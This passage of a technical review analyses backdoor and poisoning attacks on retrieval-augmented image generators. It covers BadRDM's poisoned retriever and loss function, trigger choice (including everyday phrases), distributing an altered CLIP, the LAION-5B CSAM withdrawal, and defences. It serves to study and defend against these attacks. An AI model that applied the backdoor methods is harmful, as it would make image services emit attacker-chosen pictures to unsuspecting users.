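The prompt also contains only the string and an instruction to output exactly that string, so a generator might write the letters without retrieving anything. Luo and colleagues therefore compare the whole output with the planted picture instead of just looking for the string.

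A backdoor is usually harder to achieve, because the trigger is a small addition to an ordinary prompt and the planted image is unrelated to the rest of that prompt. Suppose, in the example, that the ordinary prompt points at 0 degrees and the attacker plants an image at −60 degrees. Image A, at 20 degrees, stays closest until the trigger turns the query past −20 degrees, so a trigger that turned it by only 10 degrees would still return A. A prompt containing only the trigger could point straight at the planted image.

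Luo and colleagues' work therefore narrows the claim without refuting it. A trigger can work with a clean retriever if the planted picture shows the trigger and the trigger makes up most of the prompt. The experiments did not test how many ordinary words a user could add before the search returned something else.

A rare but real subject might work better as a trigger than random letters. If a database contains only one picture of a little-known statue, a prompt that names the statue may retrieve that picture even if the prompt also mentions other things. The attacker would need no secret string, because people interested in the statue would type its name themselves. But the planted picture would still have to look like a match for the statue. The attacker would probably have to change the retriever to make a short, meaningless string in a normal prompt retrieve an unrelated picture.

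## When the provider also supplies a poisoned retriever

With a clean retriever, a planted picture has to resemble the request closely enough to outrank the genuine ones. A provider who also supplies the retriever can change which pictures it treats as close matches. BadRDM, an attack Fang and colleagues designed for this case, trains the retriever so that any prompt containing a trigger retrieves the attacker's pictures, while other prompts retrieve normal ones. In their tests on a retrieval-augmented diffusion model (RDM), more than 90% of triggered prompts produced what the attacker wanted. The practical risk depends on whether people get their retriever and images from the same provider, and there is little evidence on that.

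### What the attacker needs

The attacker publishes a database and a retriever fitted to it, and the user installs both. The attacker doesn't need access to the user's generator or knowledge of its design. To train the retriever, the attacker needs captioned images similar to those in the database, which are easy to find. Fang and colleagues used 500,000 image-caption pairs from CC3M, a public web collection.

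They tested two kinds of image generation. In class-conditional generation, every prompt is "An image of a ..." followed by an ImageNet category, and the attacker wants pictures of a different category, such as a pelican or a backpack. In text-to-image generation, the prompt can be any sentence, and the attacker wants a particular scene, such as a tiger in a forest, whatever the prompt asks for.

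The trigger in the main experiments is a short, meaningless string. Ordinary users wouldn't type it, so the attacker has to type it or get someone else to, for example by hiding it in a prompt that people copy from a website. The most likely victim is probably a company that runs a public image service on the downloaded parts. An attacker could send the service a harmless prompt plus the trigger and get a picture the company would never knowingly produce. A filter that checks only the wording of prompts would let the request through.

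### How the training moves triggered prompts

The retriever has a text encoder for prompts and an image encoder for pictures. Fang and colleagues change only the text encoder, mainly because training can otherwise collapse and leave the retriever useless. Even so, they had to restart training once or twice.

Leaving the image encoder unchanged also makes the attack harder to notice. That encoder produces the embeddings in the database, so they are the same as standard CLIP's. A user who recomputed them from the source images would find no mismatches.

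The training minimises a sum of two terms:

L = L_benign + λ L_poi

The number λ sets the weight of the poisoning term, and the attack worked over a hundredfold range of values. The poisoning term is

L_poi = −(1/N) Σ_i log [ S(e, t′_i) / ( S(e, t′_i) + Σ_j S(v_j, t′_i) ) ]

t′_i is the embedding of the i-th of N captions with the trigger added, and e is the average embedding of the attacker's chosen pictures. The v_j are the embeddings of other pictures, including the one the caption really describes. S(a, b) is exp(cos(a, b)/τ), which grows with the cosine similarity at a rate set by the constant τ. When a triggered caption is much closer to the chosen pictures than to the others, the fraction is near 1 and the term is near zero. Minimising the term pulls triggered captions towards the chosen pictures and away from the pictures they used to match. Because the captions cover many subjects,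 the encoder learns to respond to the trigger whatever the rest of the prompt is about.

In the three-image example, suppose the attacker targets image C, at 100 degrees. With a clean retriever, adding the trigger might turn the query only from 0 to 10 degrees. With τ = 1, the fraction for this query is 0.17 and the term is 1.80. If training moves the triggered query to 95 degrees, the fraction rises to 0.47 and the term falls to 0.76.

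| Image | Angle | Cosine without the trigger (query at 0°) | Cosine with the trigger, clean retriever (10°) | Cosine with the trigger, poisoned retriever (95°) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20° | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.26 |
| B | 40° | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| C | 100° | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.996 |

With k = 1, the poisoned retriever returns C for the triggered query and A for the ordinary one. The poisoning leaves the image embeddings unchanged and shifts the query's embedding only when the query contains the trigger.

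The other term keeps ordinary queries in place:

L_benign = −(1/2N) Σ_i log [ S(v_i, t_i) / Σ_j S(v_i, t_j) ] − (1/2N) Σ_i log [ S(v_i, t_i) / Σ_j S(v_j, t_i) ]

Now v_i and t_i are a picture and its own caption, without the trigger. The left half compares each picture with all the captions in the batch, and the right half compares each caption with all the pictures. OpenAI originally trained CLIP with this kind of objective.

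Fang and colleagues also ran the text-to-image attack without this term. The attack's success rate was 96.7% instead of 96.4%, but pictures from ordinary prompts got worse. Their CLIP-FID, a version of FID that compares images using CLIP, rose from 3.7 to 6.8. Keeping ordinary searches accurate therefore barely reduces the attack's success.

### From the search result to the finished picture

In these experiments the retriever passes four pictures to the generator as embeddings. At each denoising step, cross-attention multiplies every embedding c by two matrices of learned weights:

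key = W_K c,  value = W_V c

The network compares a vector for each part of the emerging image with the keys. The better the match, the more of the corresponding value it mixes into that part. The attacker doesn't change W_K and W_V, which belong to the generator, but when c comes from a picture of a tiger, the values still carry information about a tiger. Each step shifts the image slightly towards the target, and the next step starts from that shifted image and receives the same embeddings again. Over 100 steps, the small shifts add up to a different picture.

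In the main experiments, the generator receives the embedding of the prompt as well as the retrieved pictures. As Fang and colleagues describe the system, the poisoned text encoder seems to produce that embedding too, so the trigger would turn both the embedding and the search towards the target. They also attacked a version in which the generator receives only the retrieved pictures. The success rates were nearly the same, at 90.2% for class-conditional and 95.5% for text-to-image generation, so changing the search is enough for the attack to work.

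The RDM's text-only mode protects against a bad database, but it probably doesn't protect against a bad text encoder if that encoder also produces the prompt's embedding.

### How often the attack succeeded

For the class-conditional test, Fang and colleagues chose the four pictures per category from the ImageNet database that a separate classifier recognised with the most certainty. Using these as targets gave a success rate of 90.9%, compared with 84.8% for randomly chosen pictures of the category and 75.6% for the average of all its pictures. The 90.9% rate required no new entries because the targets were already in the database.

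For text-to-image generation, the researchers used Stable Diffusion to repeatedly generate images of the target scene. They picked the four that best matched the description and added them to the 20 million OpenImages crops.

| Measure | Class-conditional | Text-to-image |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate, unpoisoned system | 0.25% | 0.54% |
| Success rate, three earlier attacks | 54.1% to 62.1% | 51.9% to 68.9% |
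| Success rate, BadRDM | 90.9% | 96.4% |
| FID on ordinary prompts, before and after poisoning | 20.7 and 19.1 | 22.1 and 21.6 |
| CLIP-FID on ordinary prompts, before and after poisoning | 11.2 and 6.4 | 5.5 and 3.7 |

Each success rate is an average over ten target categories or scenes. Fang and colleagues used an image classifier to score the class-conditional outputs and the vision-language model Qwen2-VL to check whether the others fitted the target description. They ran each experiment only once, so gaps of a point or two mean little. They adapted the earlier attacks (PoiMM, BadT2I and BadCM) from work on other problems. These attacks' lower scores show that BadRDM suits this task better, as expected of the only attack designed for it.

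Image quality probably improved because the ordinary term trains CLIP further on half a million captioned pictures, and an honest provider could get the same gain by training on that term alone. Not every measure clearly improved. The main results give the average similarity between ordinary prompts and their pictures as 0.304, up from 0.297 without poisoning, but the appendix gives 0.294 for what looks like the same system. Still, a user who compared the two retrievers on normal prompts would probably prefer the poisoned one.

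The attacker doesn't need all four pictures. One planted picture gave a success rate of 89.6%, two gave 91.2%, and three did as well as four. Success was lower, at 82.8%, when Fang and colleagues used the single existing picture that belonged to the target caption instead of generated ones.

The main text is the reliable source for the proportion of planted pictures, which is four in 20 million, or 2 × 10⁻⁷. The appendix misprints this rate once as 2 × 10⁻¹, a fifth of the database, and elsewhere gives the database size as 2 × 10⁸, which is ten times too large.

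The attack also works across different user settings. It remained effective when the system retrieved from 1 to 32 pictures. At least 28 of the 32 must have been genuine, but the poisoned retriever had moved the triggered prompt to a part of the embedding space where the genuine neighbours also resembled the target. The attack worked about equally well with three other retrievers, ALIGN, SigLIP and EVA-CLIP, with class-conditional success between 91.0% and 91.9%.

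### Triggers that people type by accident

Fang and colleagues repeated the text-to-image attack with ordinary phrases as triggers. The success rate was 97.8% for a pair of phrases naming the styles of famous painters and 98.4% for a pair of common ways to say that one likes something. A user who asked for a train in one of those painters' styles would get the attacker's scene instead, without anyone having to trick them into typing the trigger.

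Work on text systems has used similar triggers. *Phantom* (2024) uses the name of a basketball player, and *TrojanRAG* (2024) uses everyday requests so that users activate the backdoor unintentionally.

An ordinary phrase affects more people than a meaningless string, but it also makes the attack easier to discover, because everyone who uses the phrase gets the wrong picture. The quality scores in the experiment wouldn't show this because they come from captions of everyday photographs, which rarely mention a painter. As with planted pictures, the provider's best choice is a phrase few people test, such as the name of a local politician or a small company's product.

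### A second team's weaker results

*Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* (2026) introduces an attack called JOB and reruns BadRDM for comparison. In the text-to-image test, on a database of 50,000 images, BadRDM's retrieval succeeded about 70% of the time, but the generator produced the target only 38% to 40% of the time. Results on ordinary prompts also worsened. Accuracy fell from 65.9% to 53.1% with one sampling method and from 61.8% to 54.6% with another, and FID rose from about 16 to 19.

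These results are hard to reconcile with 96.4% and improved image quality. Researchers who rerun a competitor's method have less reason to tune it, and this could also be true of the earlier attacks that Fang and colleagues reran. The new test may also be harder, since JOB itself reached only 53% to 57%.

Another possible explanation is that an unaltered encoder supplied the prompt's embedding. The generator would then receive the original request together with pictures of something else, and could follow the request over the pictures. *Red-teaming Retrieval-Augmented Diffusion Models via Poisoning Knowledge Bases* lists such conflicts between prompts and retrieved images as a weakness of earlier attacks.

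Without a third replication, 96.4% is best read as the success rate the attack can reach when its designers run it. Even a 38% success rate would be a serious problem for a public image service, because an attacker can send the prompt several times.

### Which part carries the risk

The two parts can each be clean or poisoned, and Fang and colleagues measured three of the four combinations for text-to-image generation.

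| Retriever | Database | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Clean | 0.54% |
| Poisoned | Clean | 81.2% |
| Poisoned | Poisoned | 96.4% |
| Clean | Poisoned | Not measured, expected to fail |

Replacing the clean retriever with the poisoned one adds about 81 percentage points, and adding the four pictures adds another 15, so most of the risk in this attack comes from the retriever.

The three-image example shows why the attack can work with a clean database. If C is a genuine picture that happens to show what the attacker wants, the poisoned retriever can find it without the attacker planting anything. The target scenes included a horse running on grass and a street in the rain, and a collection of 20 million crops probably contains plenty of both. Planted pictures would matter much more if the attacker wanted something no genuine picture shows, such as a politician at an event that never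 happened. It is also unclear how much of the 81.2% depends on retrieved pictures, because the changed prompt embedding may account for some of it. Repeating the test on the version that receives only pictures would settle that.

Fang and colleagues argue that a clean retriever can't find the planted pictures because it has never learned to connect them with the trigger. The strings that Luo and colleagues planted are one exception, and JOB is another. JOB leaves the retriever and the generator unchanged and searches for a five-word phrase that brings up the planted pictures when added to an ordinary prompt. In the text-to-image test, retrieval succeeded 74% to 78% of the time. Four older methods of searching for trigger phrases, adapted to the same task, produced the target 30% to 50% of the time.

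JOB's phrases describe their targets indirectly. One for tigers mentions orange and black stripes. A clean retriever correctly matches that phrase with a tiger, and the phrase alone may lead the generator to draw one. JOB's database was also 400 times smaller than the OpenImages crops, so the planted pictures competed with fewer others. JOB therefore shows that a clean retriever isn't a complete defence, but the attacker has to find words that already suit the picture, whereas a poisoned retriever lets the attacker choose any words.

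A user who installs a stranger's retriever still faces most of the BadRDM risk, even if they build the database from their own photographs. Combining a stranger's database with CLIP from OpenAI avoids BadRDM but leaves the user exposed to false pictures of real subjects.

With BadRDM as tested, users could easily switch back to OpenAI's text encoder, because the embeddings in the database are still compatible with it. A provider could prevent this by also retraining the image encoder and publishing embeddings that standard CLIP can't search. Users would then have to keep the provider's retriever or embed every picture again, which is impossible if the download contains no pictures. But retraining both encoders would make the training less stable, and a suspicious user would have reason to ask why standard CLIP doesn't work with the database.

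### Whether users would install the provider's retriever

*ImageAuditor* (Zhang, Yu et al., 2026) states that deployed systems "overwhelmingly adopt off-the-shelf CLIP variants" as retrievers, because training a custom one is expensive and rarely improves the search. The public RDM release is consistent with this, since its code loads OpenAI's CLIP. If the claim is right, few users are exposed to BadRDM as its designers describe it.

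The claim has weak support, though. Zhang and colleagues cite six research papers and no survey of companies or products. The claim also helps justify their own method, which tests whether a given image is in someone's database. The method works best when the tester has a copy of the retriever, which is a reasonable assumption if standard CLIP models are widely used.

In an appendix, Fang and colleagues defend their assumption that the attacker can alter both the retriever and the database. They say this is common practice in research on RAG attacks and cite four earlier studies. They describe a provider who offers a personalised dataset with a retriever optimised for it, and call this a reasonable foundation for academic work. They add that their attack requires less than earlier attacks on diffusion models, which needed access to the victim's model.

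Precedent in research doesn't show what users do, and the cited precedents vary in how well they fit. *Phantom* attacks through the database, planting a document with text optimised so that the retriever returns it only when the trigger appears. *TrojanRAG* is closer, because it both adds poisoned texts and trains a backdoor into the retrieval step. The last argument is sound but limited, because an attacker who doesn't need the victim's generator still needs the victim to install a retriever.

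Other studies give stronger evidence that such a retriever would go unnoticed. *DisarmRAG* (2025) edits text retrievers to return malicious passages for chosen questions. A retriever edited to target one question was indistinguishable from the original on ordinary search tests. Targeting five questions lowered most scores by no more than 1% or 2%, and targeting more lowered them further. *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation* (2025) reports that a poisoned retriever for programming assistants fetched insecure code and still handled normal queries well.

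Some users have good reasons to use a retriever other than standard CLIP. CLIP did poorly on the document pages that Shereen and colleagues searched, and it probably does poorly on medical scans or machine parts too, which look little like the web pictures it was trained on. A provider who sells a collection of such images could plausibly offer a retriever tuned to it, and the customer would get better results by accepting. The scenario is therefore more realistic for specialised collections than for the general pictures on which Fang and colleagues tested it.

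Some companies rent access to a retriever instead of installing one. Zhang and colleagues point out that commercial providers such as Google offer services that return an embedding for any text or image a customer sends. The customer can't inspect the encoder and may not notice if it changes. A large company has little to gain from planting a backdoor, but its customers also rely on it to keep attackers from planting one.

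A retriever described as "off-the-shelf" can also be an altered copy. People often download CLIP from accounts other than OpenAI's, and a program that requests it by name can receive an altered version if someone takes over that name. A poisoned text encoder has the same size and format as the original and works with any database that standard CLIP can search. An attacker who distributed one as an ordinary copy of CLIP wouldn't have to publish a database or persuade anyone to accept a custom retriever, and could still expect something like the 81.2% even with a clean database.

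## How a bad knowledge base spreads and how it is withdrawn

One bad file can reach many systems because people copy code, search indices and lists of links without checking them. Copying also makes the file hard to withdraw, since publishers rarely know who has it. However, a copied system often comes with a different database, or with only instructions for getting the original one.

### Where the RDM databases ended up

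The RDM release has spread mostly as code. Rombach and colleagues give one download address for each database, and forks of their repository repeat those addresses. If someone replaced the OpenImages file on the laboratory's server, new users following the instructions in 1,617 forks would download the replacement. The laboratory could distribute a repaired file in the same way, but it would reach only people who downloaded it afterwards.

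People who already had the file would struggle to tell whether a warning applied to them, because its address has no version number and the repository Rombach and colleagues maintain has no tagged releases. The second release from Blattmann and colleagues offers another OpenImages database, which is 18 gigabytes instead of 11.

Many people who copied the code may never have used a database. Hugging Face hosts a copy of the RDM script inside a copy of Stable Diffusion, and the script runs in text-only mode unless the user adds `--use_neighbors`. With that option, it loads any array files in the folder named after the database, without checking a hash or version.

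The hosted copies have changed databases several times. afiaka87 published ten versions of the hosted RDM within about a month. The table shows what is known about these versions and the other copies.

| Copy | Databases it uses or offers | Does it load the laboratory's databases? |
|---|---|---|
| Forks of the code | Whatever the user downloads | Yes, if the user follows the instructions and switches retrieval on |
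| Paused demo on Hugging Face | It includes the laboratory's script, which lists OpenImages and ArtBench | Unclear, and the demo isn't running |
| An early version by afiaka87 | Four, none called "openimages" | Apparently not |
| A later version by afiaka87 | Fourteen, including "openimages" | Possibly, but the source of that database isn't stated |
| The version before the latest, by afiaka87 | Eleven, including "openimages" | Possibly, for the same reason |
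| The latest version by afiaka87 | A LAION subset by default | Not by default |
| Replicate's *Monkey Island RDM* | Frames from a video of a computer game | No |

None of the hosted copies clearly loads a database from the laboratory. The maker of the Monkey Island model copied afiaka87's copy and supplied a new database. A poisoned OpenImages file would therefore probably have reached far fewer people than a poisoned weights file.

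Users of a hosted service can receive a different database without asking for one. Between one version and the next, afiaka87 changed the default from a collection called simulacra to the LAION subset. A customer who always ran the newest version and didn't name a database would have started getting references from the LAION subset instead.

According to afiaka87, the images in that LAION subset come from LAION-2B, the English part of LAION-5B. Any fault in LAION-5B could therefore have reached the hosted RDM, although neither its operator nor its users downloaded the full collection.

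### Illegal images in LAION-5B

LAION-5B is the best-documented case of harmful content in a widely reused image collection. LAION collected links from the public web, and its filters missed some that led to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). There is no sign that anyone planted the images to influence a model.

Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, reported many hundreds of known CSAM images in the collection. His team at the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the abuse of online services, compared the collection with hashes of known material, including PhotoDNA, a perceptual hash. They also used image classifiers and nearest-neighbour searches to find new candidates, and outside organisations confirmed some of them.

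MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* describes how researchers used known matches to look for more abuse material in LAION-2B-multi, the part of LAION with non-English captions. PhotoDNA matched 27 entries in the first segment, and searching for the nearest neighbours of each gave the researchers 2,773 results to examine. A retriever performs the same kind of search, so an operator who finds one bad entry in a knowledge base can use the system's own search to look for similar entries to remove.

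LAION withdrew its datasets on 19 December 2023. In its notice, LAION (2023) called the step temporary and stressed that the datasets contain links, not images. After a discussion with Hamburg's data protection commissioner, it added that European data protection law requires people to delete this material immediately.

Accounts differ on whether LAION could have acted sooner. LAION (2024) complains that it heard about the findings from Bloomberg one day before publication, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. But according to 404 Media, public chats show that LAION's leaders had known earlier that illegal images might be in their datasets. Both accounts can be true, because LAION could have known that a collection of billions of links probably contained illegal images without knowing which links to remove.

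The withdrawal also affected search services. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) had announced an index of LAION-5B that people could query online or download and run themselves. Other software, including a search function in the Wolfram Function Repository, relied on the online version. LAION says it took down all known accessible copies of the dataset and everything derived from it. That should include the online index, though neither of its notices mentions the search service. Willison's search engine was also unavailable by 20 December, probably for the same reason.

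Unlike a hosted index, a downloaded one keeps working, and its owner may never hear that the publisher has withdrawn it.

### How LAION cleaned the collection

LAION released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, on 30 August 2024, just over eight months after the withdrawal. LAION had to find the illegal entries without opening the images, because viewing them can be a crime.

In early 2023, LAION computed hashes of the images in LAION-5B as a defence against poisoning, in response to work by Carlini and colleagues on expired links. This later allowed LAION to compare the hashes with about 16 million from two child-protection organisations, the Internet Watch Foundation and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, and with others from Thiel. After allowing for overlap between the lists, it found 2,236 matching links, or 0.000038% of the collection.

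LAION calls 2,236 a strict upper bound because many of the links are probably dead. Stanford had found 1,008 that still worked in December 2023. But the bound covers only material that the organisations already knew about and that the hashes could match. LAION used ordinary hashes, which could have missed a resized or recompressed copy of a known image.

Dead links also matter less to someone who downloaded the pictures while the links still worked, because the pictures may still be on that person's disk.

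Publishing a list of the 2,236 links would have given people directions to illegal images. LAION therefore removed those links along with a much larger group that a classifier and a keyword filter had marked as suspicious. The less strict of the two new versions omits about 65 million entries, or roughly 29,000 for each of the 2,236 links. Owners of an old copy can delete every entry that is missing from the new version without learning which ones were illegal.

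They lose about 1% of the collection this way. The stricter version, which also leaves out most other sexual content, omits 176 million entries, or 3%. The strict hash check on CC3M would have discarded far more, 62% of the images still online.

LAION gave the size of the original dataset as more than 5.85 billion entries and that of Re-LAION-5B as about 5.53 billion. The difference of about 320 million is larger than either of the reported removals. There may be a simple explanation, such as duplicates, but an owner would find it hard to confirm the cleaning by counting entries.

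### Copies and models that remained

LAION could remove its own files but could only ask others to delete their copies. It urged laboratories to move to the new version, and nobody has published how many did. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* had warned that open datasets are hard to clean or stop distributing when no central authority hosts the data. The new version requires users to register and state their affiliation. LAION doesn't present registration as a recall measure, but it creates a list of people to contact if someone finds another problem.

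The LAION subset in the hosted RDM shows how easily a cleanup can miss a derived database. Its latest version is older than Re-LAION-5B, so probably nobody has filtered it against the new list. A random selection of 4 million entries from LAION-5B, the same size as the subset, would include one or two of the 2,236 links. A classifier picked attractive pictures for the actual subset, which may well contain none of the links, but a customer has no practical way to check.

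Models trained on the collection are harder to recall than databases. In Fortune (2023), Thiel suggested that platforms stop offering an older version of Stable Diffusion, especially if it had no safeguards and people often used it for abusive images. The report also recommended withdrawing models trained on LAION-5B where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024), citing TechCrunch, says that Runway, one of the companies behind Stable Diffusion, had recently removed version 1.5 from Hugging Face. The article gives no reason for the removal.

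More than a year after the removal, researchers still used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to study how a compromised image generator can affect other models.

### When generated images become training data

A company might use an image generator with a poisoned knowledge base to make thousands of training pictures for another model. If the pictures carry the attacker's content, the second model may learn it. Deleting the bad entry from the knowledge base would then fix the generator but not the second model, whose weights have already changed.

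Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the later part of this route in *Data-Chain Backdoor*, but their source was a generator with a backdoor in its weights, and their system didn't retrieve anything.

The attacker chooses a target class, such as golf balls, and adds a faint pattern to the training pictures of that class:

x̃ᵢ = τ(xᵢ) if yᵢ = y′, and x̃ᵢ = xᵢ otherwise

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, y′ is the target class, and τ is the operation that adds the pattern. The labels stay correct. A diffusion model trained on these pictures learns to generate golf balls with the pattern and everything else without it.

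The victim downloads this generator, uses ordinary prompts to generate pictures of every class, and mixes them with an equal number of real photographs. A classifier trained on the mixture learns to associate the pattern with golf balls. The attacker can later add the pattern to a picture of something else, and the classifier will label it a golf ball.

Lu and colleagues tested five patterns on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. They also compared the attack with the older method of adding the pattern directly to the victim's photographs.

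| Pattern | Success when the attacker poisons real photographs | Success through a generator trained with all target-class pictures marked | Success through a generator trained with half of them marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIG | 96.8% | 99.6% | 76.3% |
| LC | 67.3% | 72.2% | 14.1% |
| Narcissus | 98.8% | 63.3% | 58.6% |
| COMBAT | 97.7% | 75.0% | 63.5% |
| U-COMBAT | 97.7% | 79.8% | 65.2% |

SIG, which adds faint stripes, survived best. The more detailed Narcissus and COMBAT patterns lost strength because the generator didn't reproduce them accurately. The classifiers were right on at least 94.1% of normal pictures, compared with 93.8% for a classifier trained only on real pictures. A victim who checked accuracy would have correctly concluded that the generated pictures helped.

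Training a large generator from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Lu and colleagues also fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5, which took about an hour. Simple fine-tuning with COMBAT gave a success rate of only 2.5%. The rate rose to 46.5% after they changed the training objective and designed U-COMBAT, a smoother version of the pattern that survives the model's image compression. SIG reached 63.7%. These tests used stronger patterns on the final pictures than during training (2.5 times as strong for U-COMBAT), so the rates would probably be lower at equal strength.

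The results don't transfer directly to a poisoned knowledge base. An RDM receives only embeddings, which probably don't preserve faint stripes. Systems that pass whole pictures to the generator might preserve more. A poisoned knowledge base also affects an output only when the search returns a bad entry. The last column of the table shows that success falls when only some of the pictures carry the pattern.

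Visible errors would probably spread more easily than hidden patterns. If a poisoned database makes a generator draw a rare bird in the wrong colour, a classifier trained on those pictures could learn the wrong colour. Lu and colleagues didn't test this. The risk is greatest when the company has no real photographs of the bird to include in the training data, which is also when it has most reason to generate pictures.

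### Deleting an entry and finding what it affected

Removing a bad entry from a knowledge base takes minutes or hours, depending on how long the index takes to rebuild. Removing what a model has learned usually requires retraining, and training the main RDM took 48 days of A100 time. Blattmann and colleagues' design therefore makes bad data faster to withdraw, provided that users delete the entry correctly.

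With the RDM files, deleting a bad image only from the embeddings would give every later entry the wrong picture, because the index would still return the old row numbers. Suppose rows 1, 2 and 3 hold images A, B and C, and a user deletes A from the embeddings but keeps the old index. A query that matches A still returns row 1, which now holds B, and a query that matches B returns row 2, which now holds C. Users have to rebuild the index as well, and those who downloaded a ready-made ArtBench index may not realise this.

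A user also has to work out which earlier outputs relied on the entry. During each search, the RDM script looks up the identifier and crop coordinates of every retrieved picture, but it saves only the generated pictures, which it numbers in sequence. A few extra lines of code would save the identifiers too.

Without those records, the user can repeat the searches. The prompt, retriever, database and index determine which entries the generator received, so a user who kept all four can find the affected outputs without generating anything again. Blattmann and colleagues measured 0.95 milliseconds per search, and at that speed a million prompts would take about 16 minutes, plus the time to embed them. This requires keeping a copy of the bad database where the running system can't reach it. The user can't keep illegal images, but could keep identifiers or hashes of the removed entries instead.

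Customers of a hosted system can do much less. The hosted RDM returns a picture and a caption but not the entries it retrieved. afiaka87 advises customers to request an exact version by its hash, because the model is likely to change. This protects them from a bad update, but it could keep them on a bad database after the operator has published a repaired one. Anyone who pins a version needs a way to hear about recalls, such as a mailing list or a notice that their software checks automatically, but the RDM release has neither.

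### Evidence of deliberate tampering

None of the research or incident reports described so far includes a confirmed case of someone maliciously altering an image knowledge base in use. The attack studies used test systems the researchers had built. Carlini and colleagues looked for signs of real attacks through expired domains and found none, and Hugging Face reported no evidence of tampering with public datasets after the July 2026 breach. Neither investigation was a systematic search for altered image databases.

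The lack of published reports is fair evidence that crude attacks are not widespread. Users would probably notice a database that returned the same odd picture for many requests, and some would publish what they found. Attackers also have little reason to target the RDM release, which has few known users.

The lack of reported cases is much weaker evidence against careful attacks on a few subjects. Someone who receives a plausible but wrong picture may not suspect the database, and users of the RDM files have little to check them against. The illegal images in LAION-5B stayed in a famous public collection for more than a year, even though child-protection organisations had hashes of many of them. Nobody keeps a comparable list of misleading but legal photographs, so a planted one would probably be harder to find.

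## Which defences work for someone who downloads a knowledge base

A user who has the images can discard the rest of the download and rebuild it with trusted software. This removes poisoned retrievers, doctored embeddings and mismatched indices, and often costs less than checking them. Rebuilding doesn't remove false pictures of real subjects, which no tested defence reliably stops. A user who has only embeddings can at least replace the retriever. Researchers have mostly tested other measures, such as repairing the retriever or rewriting requests, and most of those either failed or made normal results worse.

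### Inspecting the pictures before use

Fang and colleagues suggest that users filter the database for harmful content with a vision-language model such as Qwen3-VL. They expect this to be highly accurate but didn't test it. If such a model can process ten pictures a second on an A100, which is a guess, 350,000 pictures would take about ten hours and cost $50 at the rate used earlier. The 20 million OpenImages crops would take 23 days and cost about $2,800. If the model wrongly flagged one crop in a thousand, a person would have to check 20,000 crops, which is tedious but possible in a day.

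The filter should work when the planted picture is objectionable in itself, like the gun on a table that was one of the ten target scenes in the BadRDM experiments. The other scenes included a rooster on grass and a house on a lake, which contain nothing for a filter to flag. The house is a problem only when the system returns it to someone who asked for a frying egg, and a filter that checks one picture at a time can't detect that.

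Pictures that show something false are also hard to filter. Liang and colleagues ran two automatic checks on 180 of their edited images. TruFor, a program that detects image forgery, flagged seven of them (3.9%). Its average score was 0.11, well below the threshold of 0.5. In the second check, GPT-5.4 wrote a caption for each image, a safety filter searched the caption for hidden instructions, and Qwen3.6-Plus checked the caption's claims against the web. This blocked 41 images (22.8%). A caption of the Rembrandt portrait may not mention what he is holding, so the fact-checker would have no false claim to find.

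The caption check did much better against attacks that depend on text. It blocked every sample from PoisonedEye, which plants instructions to the generator, and it often caught the false captions from MM-POISONRAG, so it is worth running if the system passes the provider's text to the generator. Liang and colleagues don't report how many genuine entries either check would reject.

A team that knows which questions matter can ask a model about specific details instead of requesting a general caption. It could ask what Rembrandt is holding, then compare the answer with the museum's description. This is practical for a few hundred facts but not for a whole collection.

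Liu and colleagues tested two ways to clean the images. One was to remove duplicates by comparing SHA-256 hashes, which takes almost no computation. Against planted pairs that reuse the user's own photograph, this cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 78% on OVEN, their second database, because it left one planted pair per question instead of five. It had no effect on the version of the attack that uses generated pictures, because those were all different. An attacker could also avoid it by changing one pixel in each copy, so a user should also look for near-duplicates, for example with a perceptual hash.

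The other method, purification, uses a diffusion model to redraw each image and remove small pixel changes. On OVEN, it reduced the success rate of the generated pictures, which relied on such changes, from 88% to 22%. The success rate with the user's own photograph fell only from 96% to 92%, since that picture had no pixel changes to remove. Purification also lowered the share of correct answers without an attack from 82% to 70%. Processing 335,135 images took about 23 hours on four A100s, or roughly one second of A100 time per image. At that speed, 20 million images would take 229 days on one A100, almost five times as long as training the main RDM. Few small teams would spend that much computing time on a defence that also makes normal answers worse.

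### Testing a file of embeddings

Users can't inspect the images if the provider supplies only embeddings, so Fang and colleagues tried to find their four planted entries from the embeddings alone. They ranked every entry in the database by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour, from most isolated to least, and repeated this for six values of k from 1 to 32. The best rank for any planted entry was about 12,000th, and most ranks were in the millions.

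The failure makes sense because the planted pictures show ordinary scenes, which have many genuine neighbours in a database of this size. All four also show the same scene, so each probably has the other three as close neighbours.

A team could delete the 12,000 most isolated entries, or 0.06% of a 20-million-entry database. For four of the six values of k, this would have removed one of the four planted pictures. The other three would still be enough for the attack to work, since a single planted picture gave a success rate of 89.6%.

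The table of published ranks also probably contains an error. Its 24 results contain only seven different numbers, which repeat to five digits across different pictures and different values of k. Ranks recalculated with a new k should almost never match so exactly. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well this kind of detection works.

Fang and colleagues also argue that users can't filter by meaning when the provider releases only vectors. This seems too pessimistic for CLIP embeddings, which let people search pictures with words. The maker of a children's drawing program could embed the phrase "a handgun", find the thousand nearest entries and delete them without looking at the pictures. This filter would remove some harmless pictures, miss any subject the maker didn't think of, and be unable to separate a true picture of a subject from a false one.

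An adversarial hub is an entry that comes up for many unrelated requests. To look for hubs, a team can run 10,000 varied captions through the search and count how often each entry appears. At the search speed measured for the RDM, this takes about ten seconds, plus the time to embed the captions. Some genuine pictures will also appear often, so the team should investigate the most frequent entries before deleting any.

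An unusually high similarity score is another warning sign. Ha and colleagues found that images adjusted for the retriever were 31% more similar to the questions than genuine images on one benchmark and 41% on the other. A team could measure the normal range of scores with images it trusts and reject anything well above it. A provider who knows the whole database can evade this check by making a planted entry only slightly more similar to the question than the best genuine match. None of the attack papers includes a test of the search by subject, the hub count or an upper limit on similarity.

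### Replacing the retriever and recomputing the embeddings

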